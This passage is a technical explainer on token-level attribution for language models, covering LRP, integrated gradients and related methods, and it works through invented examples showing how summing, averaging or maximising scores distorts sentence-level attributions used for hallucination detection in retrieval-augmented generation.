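# Turning token-level attribution into graphs of semantic fragments: noise, averaging and the loss of faithfulness

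## Attribution scores for single tokens, and the matrix they form

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Many were first built for classifiers, which produce one label per input. A large language model instead generates text one token at a time, and an attribution method produces a new set of input scores for each generated token. Explaining a whole answer, or one sentence of it, requires combining these scores. They can be added up into a single list, or used to build a graph whose nodes are sentences or other fragments of meaning and whose edges show which fragments contributed to which others. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph, called the semantic-level internal reasoning graph (SIRG).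 Both approaches start from the same token scores, so errors in those scores affect both.

### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. If the prompt has *P* tokens, then each later token depends on the prompt and on everything generated before it:

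$$x_t \sim P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_P, x_{P+1}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

At each step, a language model picks one token from a fixed vocabulary. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this makes each step a classification problem, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain it.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches passages relevant to a user's question from a collection of documents, and a language model generates an answer from the question and the passages. The passages supply information that the model may lack, and users expect the answer to keep to them. The context is the text supplied in the prompt, such as these passages, and does not include the text the model generates.

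A base attribution method takes the model, one generated token and all the tokens before it, and returns one score for each of those earlier tokens. These scores form the generated token's attribution vector. Stacking the vectors of all generated tokens as rows gives the attribution matrix, with one column for each earlier token. The matrix has no settled name in the literature. Walker and Ewetz call it an attribution table, while *LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of SIRG, uses "relevance matrix". The SIRG paper uses "correlation matrix", although the entries are not statistical correlations.

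Suppose the context is "Oven at 220" and the model generates "Heat to 220". With invented scores, scaled so that each row adds up to 1, the matrix might look like this:

| Generated token | Oven | at | 220 | Heat (generated) | to (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | – |
| to | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |
| 220 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three columns on the left form the context block, which relates generated tokens to the context. The columns on the right relate generated tokens to earlier generated tokens, and they form a triangular block because no token can depend on a later one.

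Most of the score in the row for "to" falls on the model's own output, while most of the score in the row for "220" falls on the context. Hu and colleagues describe the same contrast in real answers. Linking tokens, which mainly keep a sentence grammatical, get most of their score from words generated earlier in the same sentence, whereas substantive tokens, which carry content, also depend on distant words in the context. Their evidence is heat maps for a few tokens, which illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is.

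### Four families of base attribution method

Perturbation methods change the input and measure what happens to the output. The plainest of them, leave-one-out, removes a single token *i* and records the drop in the output score *f*:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the leave-one-out score as its reference because the score depends only on the function the model computes, not on how the network arranges the computation. Leave-one-out takes one run of the model for every token removed. Removing tokens also leaves unnatural text, so ReAGent replaces them with plausible alternatives instead. SHAP, a related method, averages the effect of adding a token over all possible subsets of the other tokens. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of tokens, so in practice SHAP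 has to approximate this average.

Gradient methods ask how fast the output would change if the numbers representing an input token changed slightly. They are cheap, since one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all inputs. A gradient can sit near zero even for an important token, however, when the function has flattened out at that point. Integrated gradients address this by accumulating gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input *x′* to the actual input:

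$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to *f(x) − f(x′)*, the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. The choice of baseline can change the scores drastically, according to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7*. Text has no obvious neutral input, and researchers use zeros, padding tokens or average word representations.

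Attention methods use the model's attention weights as attribution scores. Each layer of a transformer mixes information from different token positions, and the attention weights set the proportions of the mix. One layer's weights describe only that layer, and by the last layer the information from different tokens has blended, so attention rollout multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers. Rollout still leaves out the content that the weights select and the feed-forward layers that process it afterwards. The scores are also not specific to the output token, because the attention pattern is the same whether the model generates "Paris" or any other word at that point.

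Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, using fixed rules to split it among the inputs of each layer. Like a gradient method, it needs only one backward pass for each token it explains, but it divides up the score itself instead of measuring sensitivity to small changes. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the rules to the attention layers of transformers, and SIRG uses this version.

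### How LRP shares out a score

The procedure begins with a logit, the raw score the model gives a vocabulary item before converting the scores into probabilities. In LRP4RAG, Hu and colleagues use the largest logit, which belongs to the generated token whenever the model picks the most likely token. The rules then distribute this value as relevance.

Most layers of a transformer contain linear steps, in which each unit *j* computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *z<sub>j</sub>* = Σ *W<sub>ji</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*. There the ε-rule gives each input a share in proportion to its term in the sum:

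$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. If they contribute 5 and −1, they receive 10 and −2. Both pairs add up to 8, but the second includes a negative score because that input reduced the unit's total.

Steps with one input and one output, such as activation functions, pass their relevance on unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues also apply this identity rule to normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between steps. A straightforward linear approximation of such a layer would assign about 99% of the relevance to a constant term, leaving almost none for the tokens.

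Attention is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The output *O* is the product of the attention weights *A* and the value vectors *V*, which carry the content of each position. AttnLRP first applies the ε-rule to divide the relevance among positions, and then splits each position's share equally between weight and value:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

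The formula for the values has the same terms, summed over *j* instead of *p*. A position whose share is 6 thus sends 3 through its value vector and 3 through its attention weight. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns raw matching scores into proportions. For this step AttnLRP has a separate rule:

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the raw matching score of position *i*, *s<sub>i</sub>* is its attention weight, and *R′* is the relevance arriving at the weights. A position passes on relevance only to the extent that it holds more or less than its proportional share. The relevance that comes through the softmax is split again, half going to the query (computed from the position that gathers information) and half to the key (computed from the position that supplies it). Repeating these steps down to the input layer gives one score per token,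 and these scores form one row of the attribution matrix.

Throughout, the total should stay the same from one layer *l* to the layer below:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)}$$

Conservation means that the scores of all inputs add up to the output quantity being explained. This gives the scores a common scale, since each is part of a known total. In practice, conservation holds with qualifications. The constant terms *b<sub>j</sub>* absorb some relevance, and so does the softmax rule, because a softmax returns equal proportions, not zero, when all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues count the absorbed amounts as preserved, following the original LRP convention of treating constants as extra inputs, but the token scores alone need not add up to the full total. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that earlier LRP methods for transformers also violated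 conservation because they ignored positional encoding, the part of the input that marks word order. Some early versions also left out the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). The meaning of an LRP score therefore depends on the choice of rules, which has to be stated along with it.

Exact conservation still allows the output to be divided among the inputs in different ways. You et al. show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the pair and the 4 each get 12, and the pair's 12 is split into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the other numbers get 6 each. Both allocations add up to 24, but the 4 has the highest score in the first and the 2 has the highest in the second. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number, since setting any of them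 to zero makes the product zero. Those scores do not depend on the grouping, but they add up to 72.

The mismatch also appears in a trained model. The same group fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews, and found that the correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out scores was 0.22 on one dataset and 0.25 on another. CP-LRP, a simpler variant that holds the attention weights constant and sends all relevance through the values, reached 0.52 and 0.26. These figures may not carry over from a small classifier like BERT to models that generate long answers, but they show that conservation doesn't prove the scores are right.

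### Faithful to the model, or faithful to the context

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to compute its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. The paper imagines a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would signal a wrong answer, but the highlights wouldn't show how the model reached any of its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. Someone who could check an explanation against the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also reject a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Explanations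 simplify, so they will fail on some inputs, and in practice an explanation needs to be faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

"Faithfulness" has a different meaning in the term "faithfulness hallucination", which refers to content in an answer that conflicts with the supplied context or is missing from it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes this from factuality hallucination, which conflicts with facts about the world. *HAD* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use broader definitions that also include conflicts with the user's instructions and contradictions within the generated text, but for RAG the relation to the context is what matters.

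One answer that Hu and colleagues analyse with SIRG shows how a hallucination differs from an error. The retrieved passages mention making sesame milk but give no method. The model's answer adds that one grinds the seeds to a powder and mixes them with water. The annotation marks this as a hallucination because the passages do not contain it, but notes that it might be correct.

Faithfulness hallucination is thus a property of the answer, whereas faithfulness on its own refers to the explanation. A faithful explanation of the sesame-milk sentence would have to show whatever the model used, including its own earlier words. Neat links from that sentence to the passages might look better but misrepresent what the model used.

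### The deletion test

Researchers can't inspect the true contributions directly, so they test faithfulness by removing inputs. The deletion test removes them in order of their scores, highest first, and after each step measures the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. If the scores picked out what the model relied on, the probability falls early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. This area is called RISE, after *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers that proposed both the deletion metric and an attribution method called RISE.

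Suppose a context has four sentences and the starting probability is set to 1. If the probability drops to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the sentences are removed one by one, the area under the curve is about 0.28. A worse ordering might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, for an area of about 0.73.

Walker and Ewetz run the test on whole sentences, replacing them with end-of-sequence tokens. They report results for Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Summing integrated-gradients scores directly gave an average RISE of 0.474, while perturbation scores gave 0.341. The perturbation method may have benefited from replacing sentences in the same way as the test does. Walker and Ewetz also report a related measure, MAS. Lower is better for both measures.

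Achtibat and colleagues use a variant that runs the removal twice, once starting from the most relevant token and once from the least relevant, and measures the area between the two curves. Higher scores are better. For Llama 2 7B predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, integrated gradients 4.05, and AtMan, a perturbation method that suppresses tokens inside the attention layers, 3.31. Input times gradient scored 0.18, close to the −0.07 of a random order, and attention rollout scored below random at −3.49. Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP themselves, but the gaps are large and show how much the choice of base method can matter before any combining begins.

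The same experiments measured plausibility separately, by checking whether the highest-scoring token fell inside the passage people had marked as containing the answer to a question. AtMan did well on this test, scoring 86% with Mixtral 8x7B, but its faithfulness score on film-review classification with Llama 2 was −0.20, worse than random. The models and tasks differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of this kind of gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Deletion tests also have weaknesses, mainly that a text full of gaps is unlike the text a model normally processes.

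### Too many numbers to read

Producing a full matrix is slow because LRP needs a separate backward pass for every generated token, which Hu and colleagues list among the limitations of SIRG. Interpreting the matrix is harder still. An answer of 300 tokens over a context of 2,000 yields 600,000 scores in the context block alone, and the triangular block of generated tokens adds another 44,850. Nobody can read that many numbers as an explanation, so they have to be combined. Bau Lab calls inputs of more than a thousand tokens overwhelming and advises aggregating the scores by sentence or by entity.

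## What is lost when scores are summed or averaged over a whole answer

The simplest way to shrink an attribution matrix is to sum or average each column, which gives every context token a single score for the whole answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the naive procedure as scoring the context once for every answer token and then averaging the results. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) sums instead, to capture each input token's total influence. The choice doesn't change the ranking of context tokens within one answer, because the mean is the sum divided by the number of answer tokens. It matters only when comparing answers of different lengths.

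Summing or averaging scores over a whole answer removes the separate scores for each answer token. A context token's total can show that it mattered to the answer, but not which part of the answer it mattered to. The totals can also be misleading.

### An answer of 30 tokens

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, of which two are substantive and 28 are linking tokens. The context contains the true source of the two substantive tokens, and it also contains a line break. With invented scores:

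| | True source | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the 2 substantive tokens | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Score from each of the 28 linking tokens | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sum over all 30 tokens | 1.48 | 2.84 |
| Mean over all 30 tokens | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| Mean over the 2 substantive tokens | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Over the whole answer, the line break's score is almost twice that of the true source, although its score for any single answer token is no more than 0.10. Over the two substantive tokens alone, the source's score is 30 times that of the line break.

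Averaging dilutes the source's score from 0.60 to 0.049, but dilution alone would not change the ranking. The line break ranks above the source because it receives the same small score from many linking tokens, which creates a systematic background that adds up. If those tokens had given it only 0.01 each, its sum would have been 0.32, well below the source's. Totals can also be distorted when positive and negative scores cancel, or when scores differ in scale between answer tokens.

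### Dilution

Dilution does its damage when scores contain random noise. Let *k* of the *n* answer tokens each give the true source a score of *a*, while the others give it nothing. Add to every score an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. The signal in the sum is *k·a*. The errors partly cancel, so their variances add up to *n·s²* and their combined standard deviation is *s√n*. The signal-to-noise ratio of the sum is therefore

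$$\text{SNR} = \frac{k\,a}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

The mean has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the sum, because dividing by *n* shrinks signal and noise equally. With *k* = 2, *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.1, the ratio is 8.5 when the answer contains only the two substantive tokens, 2.2 when it has 30 tokens and 0.7 when it has 300.

If errors are normally distributed, about 30 irrelevant tokens in a 2,000-token context would score above the source's expected total at *n* = 30, and nearly 500 would at *n* = 300. The two substantive tokens have the same scores in both cases, and only the amount of other text in the answer differs.

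By the same formula, averaging helps when enough answer tokens draw on the same source. If all of them do, then *k* = *n* and the ratio becomes *a√n/s*, which grows with length. It is 6 for one token and about 33 for 30, so averaging suits a sentence that paraphrases a single passage in its entirety. The total over the whole answer is more reliable than the score from one signal token whenever *k* is greater than √*n*, which requires at least 6 signal tokens out of 30, or 18 out of 300. These figures assume independent errors. If the errors of neighbouring answer tokens tend to go in the same direction, the noise averages out more slowly.

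Averaging can dilute scores on the source side too. To score one sentence's influence on another, Walker and Ewetz average every entry in the block of the matrix that pairs their tokens. For an answer sentence of 30 tokens and a source sentence of 20, that block has 600 entries, so two scores of 0.60 add only 0.002 to the average.

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much averaging over a whole answer weakens a hallucination detector. They split the probability of each answer token into seven contributions, including those of the retrieved context, the user's query, the earlier output and the feed-forward layers. One version of the detector used the mean of each contribution over all answer tokens, and another used separate means for nouns, verbs, numerals and other parts of speech. The second version had the higher F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that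 are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations that are flagged), in all seven combinations of model and dataset. The gains were 1.8–4.6% on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the hallucinations, and up to 22.5% on the smaller Dolly dataset.

The comparison doesn't isolate dilution, because separate means for 18 parts of speech give the classifier 126 numbers instead of 7. Adding standard deviations to the plain means, which gives it 14 numbers, did not close the gap. The Dolly figure is also shaky, since Lu and colleagues leave that dataset out of their finer comparisons because its small size makes them unstable. Their results do suggest that the useful signal is in particular kinds of words, though not always the ones a reader would expect. The context's contribution to nouns was a leading feature for Llama 2 and Mistral, while its contribution to adpositions,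 such as "in" and "of", was one for Llama 3 8B.

*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) examines the same problem in scores used to choose reasoning examples for training models. These scores average the probabilities of all tokens in a long solution. Words such as "Okay" and "Therefore" dominate the average because there are so many of them, while the few tokens that carry calculations or logical transitions add little. Averaging by reasoning step preserves more of the difference between correct and incorrect solutions, because the dilution then depends on the number of steps instead of the number of tokens. The paper averages probabilities rather than attribution scores, but the arithmetic is similar.

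### Systematic background

Summing scores over an answer partly cancels random errors but accumulates constant ones. If each of the *n* answer tokens adds an unwarranted score of *b* to a context token, the total error is *n·b*, which grows faster than the random noise of *s√n*, where *s* is the noise per token. This constant background therefore stands out more from the noise in longer answers.

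In the 30-token example, the line break ranks higher as long as fewer than about 13% of the answer tokens are substantive. It still scores higher with four substantive tokens (2.68 to 2.66), but lower with five (2.60 to 3.25). An answer ten times as long with the same proportions would produce the same ranking.

One remedy is to subtract each column's median score from its scores before adding them. The median is 0.01 for the source and 0.10 for the line break, so the totals become 1.18 and −0.16. But this works only if most answer tokens do not draw on the source. If all 30 did, which is the case where averaging works best, the median would be 0.60 and the subtraction would remove the source's score completely.

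Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, instead compare context tokens with one another. Their method, VTRACE, explains models that take both images and text. In each attention layer, a context token passes on a vector of information. To remove content that tokens share, VTRACE subtracts the average vector of all input tokens of the same kind, image or text, and scores only what remains. It does not change the attention weights, so a punctuation mark that receives unusually high attention can still get a high score for whatever is distinctive about its vector.

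Yuan and colleagues show the problem with an example in which a model correctly counts two dogs in a picture. With two earlier methods, the ten highest-scoring tokens included no part of the image, and many were option letters, punctuation or words from the question. With VTRACE, seven of the ten were image patches. But VTRACE also traces influence through intermediate text and rescales the image scores, so the improvement can't be credited to the subtraction alone.

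### Cancellation

Some base attribution methods, including LRP, produce negative scores. Suppose a context token scores +0.50 for one answer token and −0.45 for another. Its scores sum to 0.05, about what an irrelevant token might get, even though it strongly affected both answer tokens.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, ask how the context changes the log-probability of a complete, fixed response:

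$$F(x;y) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response. They compute *F* twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen context tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, and then divide the difference among those context tokens. A token with a positive share supported the response as a whole, and one with a negative share opposed it. Because the target is itself a sum over the response, +0.50 and −0.45 should combine to 0.05. In one of their examples, the question asks about the author of a play, and the passage names both the playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. Both names are possible answers, and the signs show which words in the context support the response and which oppose it.

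DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. A net score can therefore rank inputs well when the goal is to explain the response as a whole. But the deletion test, like the net score, measures the probability of the whole response. If a token helped one part and hurt another by a similar amount, removing it barely changes that probability, so the test can't show that the token mattered to both parts.

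*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) offers a way to measure cancellation. For a segment *S* of *N* tokens with integrated-gradients scores IG, it defines two quantities:

$$\text{Strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_{o \in S} |\text{IG}(o)|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_{o \in S} \text{IG}(o)\right|}{\sum_{o \in S} |\text{IG}(o)|}$$

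Consistency is 1 when all scores have the same sign and close to 0 when they cancel. For scores of 0.50 and −0.45, consistency is about 0.05, while strength is 0.67. Dividing by √*N* keeps long segments from getting a high strength just because they contain more tokens. The sums here run over the tokens of one segment, but the consistency ratio would work equally well down a column of an attribution matrix.

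Taking absolute values before summing prevents random noise from cancelling, so it builds up as background. Normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average absolute size of about 0.08. Over 30 answer tokens, an irrelevant context token would therefore total about 2.4. A source with two scores of 0.60 and noise on the other 28 tokens would total about 3.4. The source would still rank higher, but much of its total would be noise.

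Cancellation can also occur before any scores exist. FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, does not score answer tokens separately. In each layer it adds together the vectors that represent them, giving *Y*, and adds up what a context token contributed to each of them, giving *Z*. It then measures how much smaller *Y* would be without *Z*:

$$\text{Proximity}(Z, Y) = \max(0,\ -\lVert Y - Z\rVert_1 + \lVert Y\rVert_1)$$

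Adding the vectors together before scoring them is much faster, because the slow part of the calculation happens once per context token instead of once for every pair of context and answer tokens. Pan and colleagues report speedups of more than 130 times. But vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel. In one dimension, for example, a context token might contribute 2 to an answer token whose value is 4, and −2 to another whose value is −4. Scored separately, each pair has a proximity of 2. If they are added first, the sums *Y* and *Z* are both zero, and so is the proximity. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions and are unlikely to cancel completely, but they can still partly cancel.

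### Unequal scale

A sum gives more weight to answer tokens whose scores are larger overall. In LRP4RAG, each answer token's row of scores adds up to its logit, to the extent that conservation holds. Suppose one answer token has a logit of 30, with 20% attributed to source A, and another has a logit of 10, with half attributed to source B. Source A then gets 6 and source B gets 5. If each row is scaled to add up to 1, the order reverses, and A gets 0.2 while B gets 0.5.

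Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the absolute size of a logit is partly arbitrary, and a larger logit doesn't make an answer token more important. Scaling the rows removes this problem but gives every linking token the same total weight as every substantive one, which makes dilution more likely.

Log-probabilities have a clearer meaning, but their gradients can be small for tokens that the model predicts with high probability. The gradient of log *p* with respect to the chosen token's own logit is 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) traced a model's predictions back to its training documents and found that the usual loss function, −log *p*, can suppress the gradients of useful high-probability tokens. Attribution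 to a prompt is a different task, but the model may also predict a name copied from a retrieved passage with near certainty.

Comparing two complete runs, as DeltaTrace does, can avoid this. In an invented example, a copied name has a probability of 0.98 with the passage and 0.01 without it, so its log-probability changes by about 4.6. The word "the" goes from 0.90 to 0.85, which changes its log-probability by less than 0.06. The unequal scale is useful here because the answer tokens that depend most on the context also dominate the sum.

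Scale can also differ between context tokens. For models that take images and text, Yuan and colleagues measure how far the log-probability of the response falls when they mask all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or both. They then rescale the image scores so that the totals for image and text match these measured effects. The ranking within each stays the same.

### Taking the maximum instead

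A score of 0.60 can't be diluted if the summary keeps only the highest score in each column. But the maximum is sensitive to stray peaks, since a single mistaken score is enough to put an irrelevant token at the top. Add a full stop to the example. One linking token gives it 0.70 by mistake, and the other 29 answer tokens give it 0.01 each:

| Way of combining the scores | True source | Line break | Full stop |
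|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 1.48 | 2.84 | 0.99 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Share of tokens scoring at least 0.3 | 6.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Mean over the 2 substantive tokens | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Taking the maximum correctly ranks the line break last but wrongly ranks the full stop first. Summing keeps the full stop below the source but wrongly ranks the line break first. Stray peaks are more of a problem in longer answers, because each additional answer token has its own highest-scoring context token and can add another peak.

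*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) uses a rule between the mean and the maximum. It links a document to a statement if the document contributes strongly to at least a set percentage of the statement's tokens. In the table, requiring a score of 0.3 on at least 5% of the tokens would select only the true source. But the right percentage depends on the answer's length. The same two substantive tokens would make up only 0.7% of a 300-token answer, so a 5% threshold would miss the source.

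### How LRP4RAG uses averaged relevance

LRP4RAG, which Hu and colleagues first posted in August 2024 and revised in 2025, shows how useful averaged scores can be for detecting hallucinations. It builds on the observation that answers without hallucinations tend to have higher relevance between prompt and answer. In box plots for two Llama 2 models, such answers have a higher median relevance, although the scores overlap.

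The 2024 version reduces the matrix to two vectors by averaging each column into one score per prompt token and each row into one score per answer token. Because prompts and answers vary in length, Hu and colleagues then resample each vector to a fixed length by averaging neighbouring entries. Shrinking 2,000 entries to 220, for instance, combines about nine tokens at a time. A classifier uses the resampled vectors to predict whether the answer contains a hallucination.

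Before training any classifier, they tried a simple threshold. They scaled the relevance scores to lie between 0 and 1, averaged them, and labelled an answer as hallucinated if the mean fell below a cut-off. They used the answers of Llama-7B and Llama-13B to 989 RAGTruth questions. Llama-7B hallucinated in 510 answers and Llama-13B in 399, so always guessing the more common class would be right 51.6% of the time for Llama-7B and 59.7% of the time for Llama-13B.

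| Accuracy on RAGTruth | Llama-7B | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common class | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| Best threshold on mean relevance | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Support vector machine on an averaged vector | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| LSTM on the resampled matrix | 58.8% | 69.9% |
| Language-model check of selected sentences | 73.4% | 71.7% |

In their main results, Hu and colleagues report that the threshold's accuracy is about 60% for Llama-7B and slightly below 60% for Llama-13B. The table uses the best values from their finer search. For Llama-7B, this is a real improvement over guessing. For Llama-13B, the threshold classifies only seven more of the 989 answers correctly than guessing would, with a cut-off chosen on the same answers. The mean still gives a weak signal for Llama-13B, since 51% of the answers flagged at that cut-off are hallucinated, compared with 40% overall.

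The trained classifiers do better. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of examples, reaches 69.2% accuracy on Llama-7B with a vector of 220 entries. Hu and colleagues tried nearly fifty vector lengths and reported the best result, so this figure is probably somewhat too high. With 215 or 235 entries, accuracy was about 66%.

The results for Llama-13B and Llama-7B conflict on whether averaging discards useful information. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, takes the resampled matrix, which retains some of the links between particular prompt and answer tokens. It beats the support vector machine by about six points on Llama-13B but loses to it by about ten on Llama-7B. The extra detail may contain as much noise as signal, or the LSTM may need more than 989 examples to learn from it.

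The 2025 revision adds a method that uses relevance to select text instead of classifying the scores directly. It sums subword scores to get word scores, averages the word scores in each sentence, and keeps the 20% of context sentences with the highest averages. Summing is sensible for subwords because it prevents a word from losing score when the tokenizer splits it. Averaging over a sentence, however, again dilutes high scores. A 20-word sentence with one word at 0.60 and the rest at 0.01 has a mean of 0.04, and would rank below a four-word sentence with 0.05 on every word.

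A language model then compares three texts: the sentences that LRP selected, the sentences that the model picks out as relevant to the question, and the answer. Disagreement between them suggests a hallucination. In one case, a user asked what a bird called the Mauritius fody looks like, and the answer said that it was endangered. The sentences that LRP selected also emphasised this, but those that the model picked out described the bird's plumage, so the model flagged the answer.

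This check has the highest accuracy on both sets of RAGTruth answers, but it is less clear how much of that comes from attribution. Hu and colleagues tested it on Dolly-15k, a set of question-answering and other tasks, leaving out each of its three comparisons in turn. Accuracy was 77.2% with all three and dropped most, by 7 points, without the comparison between the answer and the sentences the model had picked out. That comparison uses no relevance scores. Removing either of the two that do lowered accuracy by 3.4 and 5.7 points. Accuracy also fell to 66.8% when only the top 5% of sentences were kept.

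Accuracy is a safer basis for comparison here than F1. The precision and recall figures for RAGTruth match the class counts only if the positive class is hallucinated answers for the classifiers and sound answers for the language-model check. Their F1 scores therefore measure detection of different classes.

### The heat maps in the SIRG paper

The SIRG paper, by a separate team also cited as Hu and colleagues, argues that LRP4RAG processes attribution too coarsely and that summing the vectors of all answer tokens introduces substantial noise from linking text. It also says that LRP4RAG uses both maximum and average scores, although the equations in the 2024 version of LRP4RAG use only means.

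Hu and colleagues' main example is an answer about how to improve hair growth, based on three retrieved passages. Two heat maps of the prompt use darker red for higher scores. The map of maximum scores is noisy because it gathers the context that contributed most to each answer token. The map of average scores is pale, and Hu and colleagues say this is because the many linking tokens dilute the context behind the substantive ones.

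Both observations fit the arithmetic above, but the pale map is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. An average can never exceed the maximum of the same scores, so on a shared colour scale the average map will be paler even if the ranking is just as good. Showing harm would require evidence that averaging ranks the wrong context tokens highest, for example from a deletion test on each way of combining the scores.

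Another heat map combines the scores for a whole answer that lists ten uses for sesame seeds. Hu and colleagues note that the combined scores make it hard to find the hallucinated instructions for sesame milk. Even perfect scores would have this problem, because a single total per context token doesn't show which of the ten items it belongs to. Keeping separate scores for each item would solve that problem, but it wouldn't remove dilution or background within an item.

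The evidence is a few pictured examples. Hu and colleagues do not count how often the maximum picks up stray peaks or how often the average hides the true source. SIRG's better detection results do not show that its way of combining scores is better, because the system also changes the classifier and its input.

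## When token scores can be added into a score for a group

To get sentence scores from token scores, we add entries of the attribution matrix in two directions. Adding down a column combines one earlier token's scores for several generated tokens, and this is exact for some base attribution methods. Adding along a row combines the scores of several earlier tokens for one generated token. This is riskier because the total can differ widely from the effect of removing those earlier tokens together.

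### Adding over target tokens

The log-probability of a span of text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the response score *F* that DeltaTrace explains is such a sum. An attribution method is linear in its target if its scores for a sum of two quantities equal the sum of its scores for each. Gradients are linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline and leave-one-out differences in log-probability are linear too. With these methods, adding up the attribution vectors of a span's tokens gives each prompt token exactly the score it would get if the method explained the whole span at once. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) uses this property to adapt PartitionSHAP, which scores the input separately for each output token. The paper adds up these scores over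 the output tokens, which amounts to explaining the summed log-probability because Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, are linear.

A method that reports only the absolute values of gradients loses linearity. If a span's two tokens have gradients of 3 and −3, the span scores 0, but its tokens' scores add up to 6. Scaling each row of the matrix to add up to 1 also breaks the identity, because it changes the weight of each target token.

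Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, extend a method for single tokens to spans. HETA's score for the influence of token *i* on the token at position *t* combines three terms:

$$\text{Attr}_t(i) = M_t[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i^{(t)} + \gamma\, I_i^{(t)}\big)$$

The gate *M* is the token's share of the attention-weighted information that reaches position *t*, and these shares add up to 1. The sensitivity *S* measures the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability, which can be large even where the gradient is near zero. The information term *I* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's predicted distribution changes when token *i* is masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default. For a span of *K* tokens starting at position *T*, Pramanik and colleagues take the joint log-probability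 as the target and add up the scores:

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{span}}(i) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} M_{T+k}[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i^{(T+k)} + \gamma\, I_i^{(T+k)}\big)$$

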